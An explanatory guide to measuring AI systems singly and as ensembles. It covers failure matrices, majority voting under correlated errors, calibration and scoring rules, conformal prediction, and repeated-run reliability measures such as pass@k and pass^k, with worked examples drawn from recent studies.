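# How to measure AI systems case by case and as ensembles

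## Cases, models and ensembles: what is being scored

Evaluators test an AI system by running it on inputs for which the correct output is known. Each input is a case, such as a scan, a legal question or a computer task. The most common score is accuracy, the share of cases on which the output is correct. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly has an accuracy of 80%, regardless of which 20 it missed.

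Many AI systems use several models, or several attempts by one model. A clinic might take a majority vote among three models, and a software team might run one model ten times and keep the attempt that works. An ensemble is a set of models, or of runs of one model, whose outputs people use together, and each model or run is a member. The members' accuracy does not determine how well the ensemble does. Two ensembles whose members have identical scores can differ by thirty percentage points, and a small table can show why.

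### One table, read down and across

The table has a row for each case and a column for each model, with every cell marked right or wrong. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues call it the failure matrix in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). The total of a column gives one model's accuracy. The rows show which models fail on the same case, which a list of accuracies leaves out.

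Suppose three models, A, B and C, each answer the same ten yes-or-no cases and get two wrong. The ensemble answers by majority vote. The table below shows three of the ways the six errors can be distributed across the cases. Each cell lists A, B and C in that order.

| Case | Errors all apart | Errors all together | Errors in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✗ ✓ ✓ | ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✗ ✗ ✓ |
| 2 | ✗ ✓ ✓ | ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✗ ✓ ✗ |
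| 3 | ✓ ✗ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✗ |
| 4 | ✓ ✗ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 5 | ✓ ✓ ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 6 | ✓ ✓ ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 7 to 10 | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| Accuracy of each model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 100% | 80% | 70% |

When the three models err on different cases, the two correct models outvote every mistake. The vote can't correct any errors if all three models err on the same cases, so it scores exactly what each member scores. In the last column, each error is shared by exactly two models. Two wrong members are enough to lose a vote of three, so the six errors make the vote wrong on three cases, which is more than any single model gets wrong.

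Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues worked through an older version of this example in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*. They took three classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) that each got six of ten objects right, and listed all 28 ways the errors could be distributed. The accuracy of the majority vote ranged from 40% to 90%. It was higher than unrelated errors would give in 12 of the 28 patterns, equal to the individual 60% in 11, and below 60% in 5. For classifiers with 80% accuracy, their table gives 75% as the lowest possible majority-vote accuracy on ten objects. That must be a mistake, because accuracy on ten objects can only change in steps of ten percentage points. The correct minimum is the 70% given above.

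### Independence and correlation

Two models' errors are independent when knowing that one model failed on a case doesn't change the probability that the other failed on it. If two models each err on 20% of cases, independent errors would coincide on 4% of cases (20% of 20%). Errors are positively correlated if they coincide more often than that, and negatively correlated if they coincide less often. Kuncheva and colleagues calculate that a majority vote of three independent models, each 80% accurate, would be 89.6% accurate. This figure is between those in the best and worst columns of the table.

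Real models seldom meet the condition, but independence is still a useful baseline because it separates two reasons models might fail together: they may all be poor, or their errors may cluster. Toups and colleagues considered a baseline that also allows some cases to be harder than others. They kept independence as their main baseline because what is hard for one kind of model, or one person, may be easy for another.

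The standard way to summarise the table for each pair of models, used by Kim (2026) in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, is to sort the cases into four counts: both right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong. In the example, any two models are both wrong on zero cases when no errors overlap, on two when all the models fail on the same cases, and on one when exactly two models fail on each missed case. The vote scores 100%, 80% and 70% respectively. TheVote is therefore not worst where pairs overlap most, and an evaluator who kept only the pairwise counts could not work out the vote from them. Kuncheva and colleagues found the same thing in their 28 patterns: three classifiers with identical errors scored 60%, while the pattern that scored 40% had only moderate dependence between its members.

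### A real table

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce written answers, on 305 multiple-choice questions. All 15 models were right on 95 questions (31.1%) and all 15 were wrong on 5 (1.6%). On the other 205, some models were right and others were wrong. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

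Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's shortfall to correlated errors. Their evidence is that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is probably only part of the explanation. The members' accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and every vote had equal weight, so the weaker models could outvote the strong ones on a difficult question. The vote did well compared with the average of the 15 accuracies, which is about 75%, so whether voting helped depends on whether the alternative was a typical model or the best one.

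The rows can also expose faults in the test, so evaluators should read the questions that every model missed before reporting a shared blind spot. Of the five such questions, one relied on a document that the models never received, one was ambiguous and one depended on a contested point of doctrine. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", answers that the models tended to avoid.

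Scoring answers only as right or wrong also discards the wrong answers themselves, which are worth keeping. If three models give different wrong answers, the user has a hint that something is wrong, but three identical wrong answers look like confirmation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme case in which two models from different companies, with no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. It also found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more in their errors, which is a problem for anyone hoping to build a safe ensemble from the strongest models available.

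### Four things that "the whole" can mean

So far the columns have been different models, and the combination rule, which turns the members' outputs into one output or action, has been a vote. People talk about testing "the whole system" in at least four senses, and a result that is good in one sense can be poor in another.

The columns may be repeated runs of one model. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software) can complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails on repeated attempts at the same task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. Similarly, in *A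 Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), only 12 of the 24 tasks with at least one pass had a pass on every repeat. Someone who checks ten attempts and keeps a good one can rely on the share of tasks solved at least once, but someone who leaves the agent to run unattended every night needs the share solved every time.

Most people use "ensemble" to mean several models whose outputs are combined into one answer. Kim points out that evidence from repeated runs does not carry over to these ensembles, because studies of repeated sampling mostly compare a model with its own single attempt, while a mixed group is justified on accuracy only if it beats its strongest member. Kim formed all 4,060 possible sets of three from 30 language models and scored them on a multiple-choice benchmark. Majority vote beat the best member in 9.98% of the sets. In every set, however, the best member missed some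 questions that another member got right.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested both repeated sampling and multi-model ensembles on the same 200 radiology questions. Sampling each of eight models repeatedly and taking a vote over its answers changed average accuracy and the rates of harmful error by no more than one percentage point in any of three test conditions. Four ensembles of three models each did better than the average of the 34 models in the study, but on average they did not beat their own best member.

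In a chain, one model's output becomes the next one's input, and the final result may need every stage to be right. Suppose A, B and C in the ten-case table are three stages, and the chain succeeds only on cases that all three get right. It scores 40% if the errors all fall on different cases, 70% if they fall in pairs and 80% if they all fall on the same cases. Having the errors on different cases made the vote perfect, but it is the worst arrangement for the chain. Multiplying the three accuracies gives 51.2%, which matches none of these scores. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise against multiplying component reliabilities unless there is evidence that the failures are independent.

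Even the table simplifies this, because a later stage works from the earlier stage's output, and details can get lost between them. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and takes the wrong action. No component appears to have failed in isolation, so only a test of the full chain would catch the error.

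In the remaining sense, different organisations use their models separately, without combining them, and the same people pass through several of them. Toups and colleagues imagine three companies and ten excellent job candidates, with each company wrongly rejecting two. If all three reject the same two, those two get no job, but if they reject different people, everyone gets an offer somewhere. Each company's error rate is 20% either way. In this sense, a row needs only one right cell, so the three columns of the example score 100%, 80% and 100%. In practice, each company can see only its own column, so none can find the rows in which every company was wrong.

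All four kinds of whole run many times, so the volume of use is a further level of aggregation. A system that makes a harmful error in one case in 10,000 will most likely make none in a test of 200 cases, but would make about a hundred over a million uses. It is also a mistake to count incidents without considering how much use produced them. In Pan and colleagues' study of self-driving cars tested on public roads, manufacturers ranked differently by the total number of times their cars left autonomous mode than by the number per mile.

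### Why accuracy is blind to harm

Accuracy adds up the cells, so every wrong cell counts the same. A model loses one point for confusing two names for the same harmless cyst, and also one point for reading a bleed in the brain as normal. Wind and colleagues note that benchmarks usually treat all wrong answers equally. For their own test, they had a radiologist label every answer option in advance, including whether choosing it would be a high-risk error, one that could plausibly lead to serious harm if someone acted on it.

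With those labels, accuracy and safety could move in opposite directions. Wind and colleagues compared models that received reference text from a single search with models that received a report from a multi-step search. Average accuracy was higher with the report (78.1% against 76.0%), but so was the rate of high-risk errors (10.3% against 9.6%). The difference in high-risk errors is between one and two questions in 200 for a typical model, which is too small to draw much from its size but enough to show that an evaluator cannot assume accuracy and safety improve together. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), a related radiology study, also found that multi-step retrieval raised the share of models that were right on many questions. Strong agreement among the models did not guarantee that they were correct, and errors that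 three radiologists graded as moderate or high in severity persisted.

### The order of the work

An evaluation that covers both levels needs a single record of every member's actual output on every case, with the correct answer and a label for how much harm each wrong output could do. The order of the steps matters because most of them need a number from an earlier step.

1. Score each member by itself. These are the column totals, and the later comparisons start from them.
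2. Score the combined output on the same cases, and compare it with the best member as well as with the average one.
3. Measure joint failure. Count the rows on which members fail together, and set that count against what their separate error rates would produce if the errors were independent.
4. Count harm by going back over the first three steps with only the high-risk errors marked as wrong.
5. Scale the harmful-error rate up to the number of uses planned.
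6. Decide whether the system passes, against limits chosen before anyone saw the results.

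## Scoring one model: correctness, confidence and repeatability

The simplest record of one model's performance is a list showing which of its answers were right. Evaluators can learn more by asking the model how confident it is in each answer and by running it again on the same case to see whether the result repeats. Some of the resulting scores can be calculated for a single prediction, but others, such as calibration, are defined only for a collection of predictions.

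### When experts disagree about the answer

Scoring needs an answer key, and in fields such as medicine the key is often the answer that most experts chose. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this limits accuracy. If each expert has a 60% chance of choosing the majority answer on any case, another expert with the same training would score 60% on average, and would have about a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of matching the key on at least 80 of 100 cases. If experts choose the majority answer 90% of the time, that chance is 99%. A low score may therefore be due to the answer key rather than the person or model being tested.

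Their results on 500 chest X-rays fit the calculation. Five radiologists labelled each X-ray, and the majority label served as the answer key. Three other radiologists and several AI models then took the test. The three radiologists averaged 95% accuracy where the five agreed and 63% where the five split three to two.

Pooling all the X-rays can make a model look as good as the radiologists. For signs of an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 had an F1 score of 0.66 and the radiologists had 0.68. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real findings caught with the share of reported findings that are real. On the X-rays where all five radiologists agreed, the gap widened to 0.35. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when overall performance is below 80%. This requires several labels per case, because a single label doesn't show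 how many experts would have disagreed with it.

### Scoring one prediction

Suppose a model gives an answer with a stated confidence between 0 and 1. The Brier score is the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 0.9 confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

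The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. At a confidence of 0.9, it is 0.105 if the answer is right and 2.303 if it is wrong. The Brier and log scores differ most on very confident errors. A wrong answer at 0.99 has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. At a confidence of exactly 1, the Brier score is 1 and the log score is infinite. One such answer makes the average log score for the test infinite, so anyone who uses the log score has to decide beforehand how to handle confidences of exactly 1.

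Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true chance of being right is q and the model states c, the expected cost is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The model's confidence affects only the (c − q)² term, which is smallest when c equals q. Scoring by the absolute difference between confidence and outcome would instead train a model to exaggerate its confidence. For a model with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty would be 0.42 if it reported a confidence of 0.7, but only 0.30 if it reported 1.

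### Calibration and ranking

A single Brier score of 0.81 can't tell anyone whether 0.9 was the wrong confidence to state, because one in ten answers given at 0.9 ought to be wrong. That question needs many predictions. A model is calibrated if it is right on 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence, on 90% of those it gives at 90%, and so on. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

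ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The choice of bins can change the ECE substantially. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.6 confidence and 100 at 0.8, and gets 70 right in each group. With one bin from 0.5 to 1, mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is 0. With a split at 0.7, each bin has a gap of 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. Bins with very few predictions can inflate the ECE. If every bin held one prediction, a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 0.7 would have an ECE of 0.42, because the gap would be 0.3 for each right answer and 0.7 for each wrong one. An ECE therefore means little without the number of bins and predictions. It also pools harmless errors with dangerous ones, so a model can have a good ECE and still be overconfident where errors are dangerous.

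Calibration also doesn't show how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this. Among all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it is the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

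In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues describe two agents that review code. Agent A gives every review a confidence of 70%. Agent B gives 95% to the reviews it gets right and 30% to those it gets wrong. If both are right on 70 reviews out of 100, their scores are:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.125 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean Brier score | 0.21 | 0.029 |

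Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which reviews a person should check. Agent B is miscalibrated, since its 95% answers are always right and its 30% answers always wrong, but it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, and it is far better for B. ECE measures only calibration, so a team that tracked nothing else would pick A.

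Some recent agents do badly on both. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran five agents built on OpenAI's Codex five times each on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which the agent reproduces a published paper's results from its code. The agents passed 93% of runs, but their mean stated confidence was 32.1%. That gap means the ECE is at least about 0.61, however the runs are binned. The agents stated lower confidence when they had more tool errors, but the number of tool errors was unrelated to success.

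None of the five agents beat random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for underconfidence because, at a 93% pass rate on 39 tasks, each agent had only about 14 failed runs on average, and many of those were probably repeated failures on the same tasks.

### Choosing which cases to answer

A useful ranking lets the system answer the cases it is most sure of and pass the rest to a person. To measure this, evaluators sort the cases by confidence and plot the error rate against the share of cases answered. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases. Its 50 most confident answers include 48 right ones, the next 30 include 24, and the last 20 include 8. Its error rate is 4% if it answers only the top 50, 10% if it answers the top 80, and 20% if it answers all 100. If its confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right,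 the error rate would stay near 20% however many cases it declined.

Rabanser and colleagues drew curves of this kind, with accuracy in place of error, for 15 models on two benchmarks. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, dropping the least confident answers modestly improved most models' accuracy. On τ-bench, a customer service simulation, most of the curves looked the same as they would if answers were dropped at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did modestly better than random.

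How to score a declined case is a separate decision. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. That seems right for a single case, but a system that declined every case would then have a perfect record. Plotting error against the share of cases answered avoids this problem because it shows both.

Conformal prediction handles uncertainty differently. The system returns a set of possible answers, and the procedure controls how often the set leaves out the correct one. For a target of 90% with 99 calibration cases, it works like this:

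1. Run the model on 99 cases that it did not train on and whose answers are known. For each case, record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
2. Sort the 99 numbers from low to high and take the 90th as the threshold.
3. On a new case, return every answer for which 1 minus the model's probability is at or below the threshold.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its number is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct answer. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model produces large sets, so evaluators should report the size of the sets along with the coverage.

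The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hide a group that the system serves badly. Coverage of 95% on the easy 80% of cases and 70% on the hard 20% comes to 90% overall, but in the hard group the set misses the correct answer three times in ten. Evaluators can set a separate threshold for each group they can recognise in advance, such as scans from one type of machine, but each group then needs its own calibration cases. This doesn't help when the difficulty of a case becomes clear only afterwards. The guarantee also no longer holds if the cases in use differ from those used to set the threshold.

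### Running the same task again

Repeated runs give evidence about reliability that doesn't depend on what the model reports about itself. For each task, let p be the chance that one run succeeds. Two measures follow from it, and their names are easy to confuse:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, which is p^k.

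A benchmark score is the average over tasks of p, the agent's success rate on a task. Outcome consistency, as Rabanser and colleagues calculate it, is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)². That quantity is 1 for a task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for a task on which it succeeds half the time.

An erratic agent that solves each task on 80% of attempts has the same average accuracy as a steady agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the others.

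| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

Users can learn which tasks the steady agent fails and avoid giving it those tasks. The erratic agent is the better choice when results are easy to check, and a vote over several runs might also help it. The difference matters only when the same task recurs, as with a common customer request. Both agents have a 17% chance of completing all of eight different tasks drawn at random.

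Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. With c successes in n runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, applies this to an agent with 8 successes in 10 runs and gets a pass^8 of 2.2%, far below the 17% from raising 0.8 to the eighth power.

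Neither figure is reliable for a single task. With 7 successes the unbiased estimate would have been 0, with 9 it would have been 20%, and with 10 it would have been 100%. Over many tasks that each have a true success rate of 80%, the unbiased estimates average out at the correct 17%, while the shortcut of raising c/n to the eighth power averages 29%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the shortcut errs upwards because a lucky set of runs raises the power by more than an unlucky set lowers it. They also warn against applying the power to the average pass rate of a whole benchmark. For the steady agent above, that would turn a pass^8 of 80% into 17%.

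Extra runs are no substitute for extra tasks. With M tasks and N runs of each,

variance of the mean score = (variance between tasks) ÷ M + (average variance within a task) ÷ (N × M).

Running each task more times reduces only the part of the uncertainty that comes from luck within a task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, but the correct figure was 0.073, nearly three times as large. An evaluator who made that error would mistake noise for real differences between models.

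### What repeated runs have found

Agents often score much lower when every run has to succeed. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores dropped by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3.

A low pass^k can come from erratic success or from steady failure, and reporting pass@k alongside it helps distinguish the two. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical work using three types of task, labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". On the "divert" tasks, pass^3 was zero for 11 of 13 agents and at most 0.111 for the other two, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every attempt.

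Comparing pass@k at several values of k can also show what training has changed. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on 507 tasks from five business settings, before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which is further training that rewards successful attempts. The average pass rate rose in all five settings, with the largest rise in banking support, from 0.479 to 0.624. At pass@5, however, the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 it had almost vanished. Training probably made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally, without enabling it to solve many new ones. Even in banking support, the observed pass rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks, although some of those falls will be noise.

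*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* tracks changes of this kind by sorting tasks into those that an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. For the agent described earlier, these groups make up about 36%, 42% and 22% of tasks. The study then uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired results, to compare the number of successes on each task between two settings. This test counts an improvement from one success to two, which would not change the share of tasks solved on every run.

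When graders give each run a score, pass^k also depends on the pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ranked agents by pass^3 with a pass mark of 0.75 and then tried others. Between 0.70 and 0.80, the rankings stayed close to the original, with a Kendall correlation (1 means the same order) of at least 0.89. At 0.90, the correlation fell to 0.74. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the lowest score over all the runs and the mean of the worst fifth, neither of which needs a pass mark.

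### Twelve measures of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues combined most of these ideas into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | How similar the types of action are from run to run |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is from run to run |
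| | Resources | How little cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with reformatted data and renamed fields ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − ECE |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier | 1 − mean Brier score |
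| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity, counting only tasks with a violation |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. They also reworded the instructions, reformatted the data and simulated tool failures. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model judged whether it had broken any rules.

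The τ-bench set was small because the researchers left out 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, in which earlier reviewers had found errors. Accuracy was higher on the remaining tasks than on the full set, and most agents were better calibrated. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task correctly and confidently is marked wrong, which makes it look overconfident.

Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. On Princeton University's results page *Consistency on GAIA*, the six most consistent agents ranged in accuracy from 20.0% to 74.7%, but in overall reliability only from 0.72 to 0.82. The agent with 20.0% accuracy had a higher outcome consistency (0.72) than the agent with 74.7% (0.64), which is possible because an agent that fails the same tasks every time is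 also consistent.

The other measures changed unevenly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures and reformatted data well, but many lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded. Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, although agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. The Codex agents were badly underconfident on CORE-Bench, so a correction that fits one set of tasks could worsen calibration on another. AUROC generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated or, in some recent models, fell.

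The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the violations that matter most are rare, and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would lose almost nothing from its score. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so gains elsewhere can't offset a decline in it.

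Their separate safety score has a milder version of the same problem. It is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4%.

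### Weak points in the measures

Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency depends on it. If an agent's accuracy is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum rises from 0 at 50% accuracy to 0.81 at 95%. Nadgir and colleagues report that the more accurate agents were also more consistent, but their agents passed 93% of runs on average, so part of that pattern is arithmetic.

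Five runs per task also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeded on every task half the time would have a true outcome consistency of 0, but it would average 0.2 over five runs, because five runs can never split evenly. The erratic agent with a true value of 0.36 would average 0.49. If the runs are independent, an evaluator can correct for this by multiplying the measured value's distance from 1 by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of runs. The correction turns a measured 0.64 into 0.55.

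Readers found a different mistake in how an early preprint calculated outcome consistency, and the researchers thank them in the final version. *New Paper*, the researchers' post announcing the work, gave a range of 30% to 75% for this measure, so those figures are worth checking against the final version before quoting.

The high scores for coping with tool failures may reflect the test's design more than the agents' ability. The simulation triggers a fault on 20% of calls, but the published pseudocode then retries the call up to three times before the agent receives an error. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so only about one fault in ten reaches the agent (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%). If the real code works the same way, the agents had to deal with a failure on roughly 2% of calls.

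Randomness settings also differed between models. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. They acknowledge that this may overstate how reliable agents are in normal use. They couldn't do this for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so they ran those models with default settings. This could have lowered the reasoning models' consistency relative to the others.

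Whether to combine the measures at all is debatable. Consistency matters for an agent that issues refunds but is a drawback in one that suggests ideas. Rabanser and colleagues tell users to change the weights or drop measures to suit the job. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses many of the same measures but reports each one separately, and requires evaluators to set a minimum for results before the runs begin. That seems safer for anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent, because a good average can hide a score that should have ruled the agent out.

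## Scoring a combined answer against its members

An ensemble gives one answer per case, so evaluators can score it as if it were a single model. Whether the score is good depends on what they compare it with. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 95%, 70% and 70%, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when all three are right (46.55% of cases), when only the strong model and one weak model are right (39.9%), and when only the two weak models are right (2.45%). The vote's accuracy is therefore 88.9%, which is higher than either weak model's but lower than the strong model's.

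The three members average 78.3%, so the vote gains more than ten points over picking a model at random. Someone who already uses the 95% model would lose six points by switching. An ideal selector, which is right whenever at least one member is right, would score 99.55%, because all three models are wrong on only 0.45% of cases (5% × 30% × 30%).

### What each comparison is for

Comparing the combined answer with the average member shows whether combining the outputs helped. This test is easy to pass, and for some scores a pass is mathematically guaranteed. The comparison matters most when nobody knows which member is best, for example because all the models are new.

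Anyone deciding whether to pay for three models instead of one needs to compare the ensemble with its best member. Evaluators should choose that member on separate data, because the top score in a test is partly luck. If ten models all had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the highest score among them on 200 questions would average about 84%. An ensemble with a true accuracy of 82% would then seem worse than the top-scoring model, even though it was more accurate than every member.

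No rule that picks one of the members' answers can score higher than the ideal selector. Nobody can build this selector in general, because it needs the answer key, but a team that can check outputs easily may get close. Lucky guesses also raise its score. If fifteen models guessed at random on questions with four options, the ideal selector would score 98.7%, because all fifteen would be wrong on the same question only 1.3% of the time (0.75 to the fifteenth power).

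### Condorcet's calculation

The usual argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who tried to prove in 1785 that larger juries make better decisions. Take three voters who are each right 80% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512. There are three ways for exactly two to be right, each with a chance of 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128, which adds 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, the figure given earlier for three independent models. For an odd number of voters N, each right with probability p, the formula is

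If N voters are each right with probability p, independently of one another, then P(majority right) = Σ (ways to choose k of N voters) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(N − k), where the sum runs over every k above N/2.

If five voters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the majority is wrong, exp(−2N(p − ½)²), where N is the number of voters and p is the chance that each one is right. For 30 voters at 80%, the limit is less than half a percent.

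The calculation assumes that there are two possible answers, that every voter has the same accuracy p, and that the votes are independent. Voting helps only if p is above one half. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right 35.2% of the time. Condorcet noticed a further problem with even numbers of voters. If a coin toss settles ties, four voters at 80% score 89.6%, the same as three. If a tie counts as a failure, they score only 81.9%.

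Repeated runs of one model can be independent on each question and still violate the independence assumption in Condorcet's formula, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a 30% chance on the other 30. Its average accuracy is 72%. The table compares the accuracy that Condorcet's formula predicts from that average with the accuracy that voting over repeated runs would achieve.

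| Runs | Condorcet's formula | Actual majority vote | Ideal selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 80.9% | 74.5% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 74.3% | 95.0% |
| Very many | 100% | 70% | 100% |

More runs make the vote almost certain to be right on the 70 easier questions and wrong on the other 30. With enough runs, the vote scores lower than a single attempt.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and up to 30 runs per question. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a single run was right 34.3% of the time on average, and at least one of 30 runs was right on 54.4% of problems. Choosing the most common answer closed almost none of that gap. Across the five benchmarks they used for voting, a model of the kind in the table predicted the vote's accuracy to within half a percentage point on average.

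When five agents could see one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.1% to 61.9%. The single runs were probably unusually weak, because the prompts asked for an answer before any reasoning. Revising helped about as much with one other agent as with 29, and a single agent with five times the token budget also improved, by 12.4 points. A fair test of an ensemble should therefore include one member with the same token budget as the whole group.

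### Averaging numerical predictions

Averages of numerical predictions have a guarantee that votes lack. Call the true value y, the members' predictions qᵢ and their mean m. Each member's error splits into two parts:

qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − m) + (m − y).

Squaring both sides gives two squares and a cross term, 2(qᵢ − m)(m − y). The distances from the mean add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel when we average over the members. Rearranging what remains gives the ambiguity decomposition:

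(m − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − m)².

The squared error of the mean prediction equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose the true value is 10 and three models predict 8, 11 and 14, so their mean is 11.

| Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 14 | 16 | 9 |
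| Average | 7 | 6 |

The mean misses by 1, so its squared error is 1, which equals the members' average squared error of 7 minus their spread of 6. Since the spread can't be negative, the mean's squared error can never exceed the members' average squared error. But the mean can easily do worse than the best member. If the true value were 8, the mean's squared error would be 15 − 6 = 9, while the first model would be exactly right.

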